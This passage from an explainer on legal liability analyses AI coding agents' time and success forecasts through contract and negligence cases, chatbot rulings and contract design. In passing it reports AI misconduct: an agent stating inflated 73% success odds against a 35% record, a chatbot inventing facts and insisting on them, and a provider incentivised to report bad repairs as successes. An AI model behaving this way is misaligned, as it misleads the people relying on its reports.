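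An agent that says "I'll have this fixed in 20 minutes" is probably making a prediction. The statement is no firmer than Dr. McGee's estimate in *Hawkins v. McGee* that his patient would be in the hospital "not over four" days, which the court treated as a prediction. A company that wins customers by advertising "guaranteed fixes" is in a position more like McGee's when he promised a perfect hand.

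Under the contract approach in *Hawkins*, a speaker owes no more for a careless prediction than for a careful one. The English Court of Appeal took a middle position in *Esso Petroleum Company Limited v. Philip Lionel Mardon* (1976). In 1961 Esso estimated that a planned filling station in Southport would sell 200,000 gallons of petrol a year. The local planning authority then made Esso build the station back to front, with the pumps hidden from the main street, but Esso never revised its estimate. In 1963 it gave the same figure to Philip Mardon, a prospective tenant. He thought 100,000 to 150,000 gallons more realistic, but deferred to a manager with 40 years' experience. The station sold 78,000 gallons in its first 15 months, and Mardon lost all his capital.

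Lord Denning agreed with Esso that it had not guaranteed 200,000 gallons. But Esso knew the town's traffic and the sales of comparable stations, and it meant Mardon to act on its forecast. It had therefore given a warranty, a kind of contractual promise, that it had made the forecast with reasonable care and skill. Esso broke that promise when it ignored the change of plan. Denning also held Esso liable for negligence. Lord Justice Ormrod added that Esso would have owed nothing if something outside its control, such as a new traffic scheme or a rival station across the street, had ruined sales.

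Expertise was important to this result. Denning contrasted Mardon's case with one from New Zealand, in which a seller said his land would carry 2,000 sheep. Nobody had farmed sheep there, and the buyer could judge the land as well as the seller could, so the statement was only an opinion. A company with records of thousands of repairs resembles Esso. But if the engineer knows her own code and has a log of 20 similar bugs, she may be able to forecast better than the agent, which would weaken her claim.

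The timing also differs. Mardon signed a lease because of the forecast, whereas the engineer's company probably subscribed to the agent long before it gave the 20-minute forecast. The engineer might therefore find it easier to argue negligence than to argue that the forecast became part of the contract.

### What the engineer could recover

Calling the statement a promise also changes the amount of damages. The Supreme Court of New Hampshire measured Hawkins's loss as the difference in value between the hand McGee had promised and the hand Hawkins got. Denning gave Mardon no compensation for the missing gallons, because Esso had never promised them. Mardon could recover what he had lost by taking the lease, and Denning assumed that Mardon would otherwise have put his money into a better business.

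In the earlier example, a working fix is worth $100 to the engineer, an attempt costs her $10, a broken release costs her another $60, and giving the bug to her colleague instead would have gained her $20. After the failure, she is $70 worse off.

| The agent's statement | Where she should have been | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| A guarantee of a fix | $90 better off, with a working fix | $160 |
| A careless forecast | $20 better off, using her colleague | $90 |
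| A careful forecast | No claim | $0 |

She may not recover all of this. The New Hampshire court limited incidental losses to those the parties had in mind or should have expected. If she never mentioned the waiting customer, the company behind the agent can argue that it had no reason to expect a lost order. It is less clear whether telling the agent about the customer counts as telling the company.

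### What reasonable care would require of an agent

A court applying the standard from Mardon's case to a coding agent would probably start with the figures available to the company. Esso had sales from comparable stations, and the equivalent here is the agent's success rate on comparable bugs. The company's software would have to supply that figure to the model.

The company should also correct known errors. If its records show that the agent fixes only 35% of the bugs it gives itself a 73% chance of fixing, and the agent still forecasts 73%, the company is repeating a figure it has good reason to think is wrong. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that people are careless if they omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Believing the 73% cost the engineer an average of $14 per job, and fitting a curve to existing records would cost the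 company far less than that per forecast.

An agent should also state its doubts when it gives a forecast. If it cannot run the foreign-card test, it should say so before the engineer relies on its estimate, just as Esso should have told Mardon how the hidden pumps would affect sales.

Esso's figure was reasonable in 1961 and became careless only because circumstances changed. Similarly, an agent's forecast of "20 minutes" may be careful at two o'clock but misleading by 2.15, after the first repair has failed. The case gives less direct support for a duty to warn, though, because Esso repeated an old figure to a new tenant, while the agent would only have stayed silent.

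Under this standard, the company would not pay for failures caused by bad luck. If the payment provider's server goes down for an unusually long time, the forecast may still have been careful. The agent's own mistakes don't necessarily make the forecast careless either. An agent that often misreads currency rules can still give an honest forecast of 35%, as long as that figure accounts for the bugs it fails to fix because of those misreadings.

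Proving carelessness would be difficult, because a single failure is weak evidence and the company holds most of the records. The law can sometimes help by shifting the burden of proof. Under England's Misrepresentation Act 1967, which took effect too late to apply in Mardon, someone who induced a contract with a false statement of fact generally has to prove that they had reasonable grounds for believing it.

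### Who answers for an agent's words

An agent owns nothing, so it cannot pay damages, and it ordinarily cannot be a party to a contract. *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law* (Holder and McDonald, 2026) explains that English law has traditionally reserved that capacity for people and certain legal entities, such as companies. Anyone seeking money has to seek it from the deployer that puts the agent into use, the developer that built it, or the principal who relied on it. One company can fill more than one of these roles.

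The best-known case about a deployer is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said Moffatt could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. Its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims made after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

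The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents, including a chatbot, told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but lost that argument because it didn't produce them. It had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

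In an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) described the ruling as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada's chatbot had also misstated an existing policy, which the company could have looked up, whereas nobody can look up whether an agent will fix a bug by half past two. Still, the tribunal asked whether the company had taken reasonable care, and a court could ask the same about a forecast.

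German courts have gone further in treating an AI's statements as the company's own. A beauty company's chatbot falsely told visitors that its two managing doctors were specialists in plastic surgery. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that another firm had built it and that its training material contained no such claim. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected these defences, in a judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case. The judges reasoned that the company evidently had enough control over the chatbot, because it had easily stopped the false answers after the complaint with a new instruction and a keyword filter. They ordered the company not to repeat the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes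 that the ruling was not final in June and that the company could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

Developers can be liable for the products they run themselves. On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held Google directly responsible for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results, which had linked publishers to scams. The court rejected the argument that users should check the answers themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is challenging the decision. In the United States, Google failed in July to end a defamation suit over its AI's statements about the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative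 Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

By contrast, a Chinese court ruled against a user to whom a chatbot had made what looked like an explicit promise. The user, surnamed Liang, asked about a university, and the chatbot invented a campus. When he objected, it insisted that it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It later admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, where he then sued for 9,999 yuan.

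Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) sets out the court's four reasons why the promise did not bind the company:

- An AI has no legal personality, so it cannot act as the company's agent, representative or messenger.
- The company had not used the chatbot to state or convey an intention of its own.
- Social attitudes and business customs did not yet give a user good reason to rely on such a randomly generated promise.
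- The company had never indicated that it would be bound by what the chatbot wrote.

The third reason could weaken as people get used to doing business through agents. The fourth suggests that a company could bind itself by announcing that it will honour what its agent says.

The court then asked whether the company had been careless. The company had displayed prominent warnings and used common methods of improving accuracy, such as having the model retrieve documents before answering. Liang had also not proved any loss. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, comments in the same article that such companies have a duty of result for illegal content, but only a duty to take suitable measures for accuracy. The duty to take suitable measures resembles a promise about conduct.

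These rulings conflict less than they seem. Liang wanted money for a promise that had caused him no loss, while the Munich publishers wanted Google to stop making false statements about them. The publishers had never accepted Google's warnings or chosen to rely on its AI. The case of an engineer who accepts an agent's terms and then loses an order falls somewhere between these two.

She can also be liable herself. If she told the customer "It will work by 2.30", her company made that statement, and the customer will complain to her company rather than to the agent's developer. Courts may also attribute an agent's actions to its user. On 4 August 2026 a US appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a computer-access claim against Perplexity, whose agent shops on Amazon for its users. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*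 (2026), the judges reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Ballard Spahr (2026) quotes their description of the agent as "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". The decision doesn't cover forecasts, but it gives principals reason to doubt that the developer will answer for everything an agent does.

### When the agent makes the deal

The engineer's company becomes a deployer if its own agent talks to customers. According to the law firm ITLawCo's *AI agents under ECTA and agency law*, South African law presumes that a company is bound by contracts its electronic agent makes, even if no employee reviewed them. The law is often less settled elsewhere. Pulse-Z's *AI moves from labs to boardrooms* reports that a European Commission document concedes that the lack of clear answers undermines legal certainty.

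In *Autonomous systems*, Zhai (2026) argues that existing contract law is flexible enough to deal with agents' legal status, the contracts they form and their unexpected outputs. One existing rule that might apply is apparent authority, under which a business may be bound if it leads others to believe that somebody can speak for it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* favours using such established principles against businesses that deploy chatbots. It cites a February 2026 post about a customer who placed an order worth more than £8,000 after a chatbot offered them 80% off.

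If a business had let an agent handle customers' requests for fixes, and the agent promised one by half past two, apparent authority would help the customer. It would not turn "I estimate a 50% chance" into a promise, because even an agent with full authority to speak for the business would only have given an estimate.

### How contracts place the risk

Businesses can settle much of this in advance by contract. Standard software terms often supply a product "as is", disclaim any promise about results and cap the provider's liability. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) explains that generative AI contracts have mostly followed this model, with the customer responsible for how it uses the product. For agents, it describes a move towards terms common in outsourcing, including warranties, service levels based on outcomes, broader indemnities (promises to cover another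 party's losses) and rights to audit the provider.

A disclaimer can defeat even a claim for carelessness. Mardon's negligence claim depended on *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, in which the House of Lords recognised that a careless statement could create liability. The bank still won, because it had given its opinion "without responsibility". English courts can now strike out some unreasonable disclaimers. A disclaimer in a customer's contract cannot bind people outside that contract, such as the Munich publishers.

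A service level, which sets a standard for many jobs together, suits a forecast better than a guarantee on each job. Suppose a provider promises to fix at least 60% of the engineer's bugs each month and gives her a refund if it falls short. If the agent's true success rate is 70% and she sends 20 bugs a month, it will fall below 60% by chance in about one month in nine. With 100 bugs a month, this happens in only about 1% of months. The contract also has to define which bugs count. Otherwise, the provider will want to exclude hard bugs, and the engineer will be tempted to send only hard ones.

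Payment by result makes the provider bear the cost of failed attempts. If the chance of success is p, the provider breaks even by charging, for each working fix,

fee = (cost of an attempt + (1 − p) × compensation for a failure) / p

At a 35% success rate, with attempts that cost $10, the engineer would pay the following.

| What the provider covers | Fee per working fix |
|---|---|
| Failed attempts only | $29 |
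| Failed attempts and the $60 loss from a broken release | $140 |
| Failed attempts, an $8 test of every repair and a $5 loss from delay | $61 |

No sensible engineer would pay $140 for a fix worth $100. A full guarantee becomes affordable only if somebody tests the repairs before release and the test catches the bad ones. Payment by result also makes the provider bear the cost of its agent's overconfidence. If the provider believed the agent's 73% forecast and charged only $13.70 per fix, it would lose about $5 per attempt. The engineer should run the test herself, because a provider paid by result earns more by calling a bad repair a success.

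She could also ask for a warranty, modelled on Mardon's case, that the provider bases its forecasts on a record of comparable jobs, corrects known bias and reports serious doubts promptly. She would need audit rights to check that the provider complies. The warranty would probably cost the provider much less than guaranteeing results.

### Should deployers answer for forecasts?

Deployers are usually in the best position to improve a forecast because they can collect results from many customers, which a small team cannot. They also gain when someone delegates a task because of a confident forecast. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports an argument by the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. They see no reason to excuse a company for mistakes in summaries written by its AI when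 it would be responsible for the same mistakes by people it hired.

However, the Hangzhou court rejected liability without fault because it found that providers cannot sufficiently foresee or control what a model will write in reply to open-ended questions, and that strict liability could hold back the industry. One of its judges warned in the same newspaper of a chilling effect. The argument about control is persuasive for a single answer but weaker for a bias that shows up over hundreds of forecasts, because the deployer can measure and correct that bias without controlling any particular reply.

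Liability could also make forecasts less useful. Deployers might understate the chance of success, attach a warning to every forecast, or tell their agents to give none. A duty of care creates less pressure to do this than a duty to deliver the result, since a deployer that honestly forecasts a 35% chance of success owes nothing if the job fails. Deployers would still have some reason to withhold forecasts, because doing so would avoid liability for careless ones.

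Principals who expect compensation may also stop checking. The New Hampshire court's rule on damages partly addresses this by excluding losses that the injured party could have avoided with reasonable care. An engineer who skips an $8 card test and releases a broken page might therefore recover little of her $60. Moffatt did not have to double-check what the airline said about its own fares, but the engineer was releasing her own page and could have tested it.
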